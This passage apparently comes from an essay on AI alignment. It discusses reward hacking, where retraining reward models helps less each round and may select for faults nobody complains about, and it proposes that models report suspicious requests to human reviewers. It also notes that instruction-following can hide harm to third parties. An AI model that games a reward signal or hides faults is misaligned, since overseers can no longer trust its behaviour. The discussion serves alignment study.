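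*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows the decline in quality, but that each round helps less than the last. Developers who keep retraining until the complaints stop may also select for faults that nobody complains about.

One response is to look for problems across many conversations. A commenter on *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* suggested letting a model report worrying requests to the company that runs it. The company could then refer an account to human reviewers if it triggered far more reports than usual. Herd had a similar idea. The model would need a decent grasp of human values to identify which requests to report, even if its main aim was to follow instructions.

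It would also help in cases where the principal, who issues the corrections, may be happy with a plan that harms someone else. Instruction-following tends to hide this kind of split. If the coating's solvents reach the village's drinking water, the villagers have the best reason to object, but they can't give the system a new instruction.
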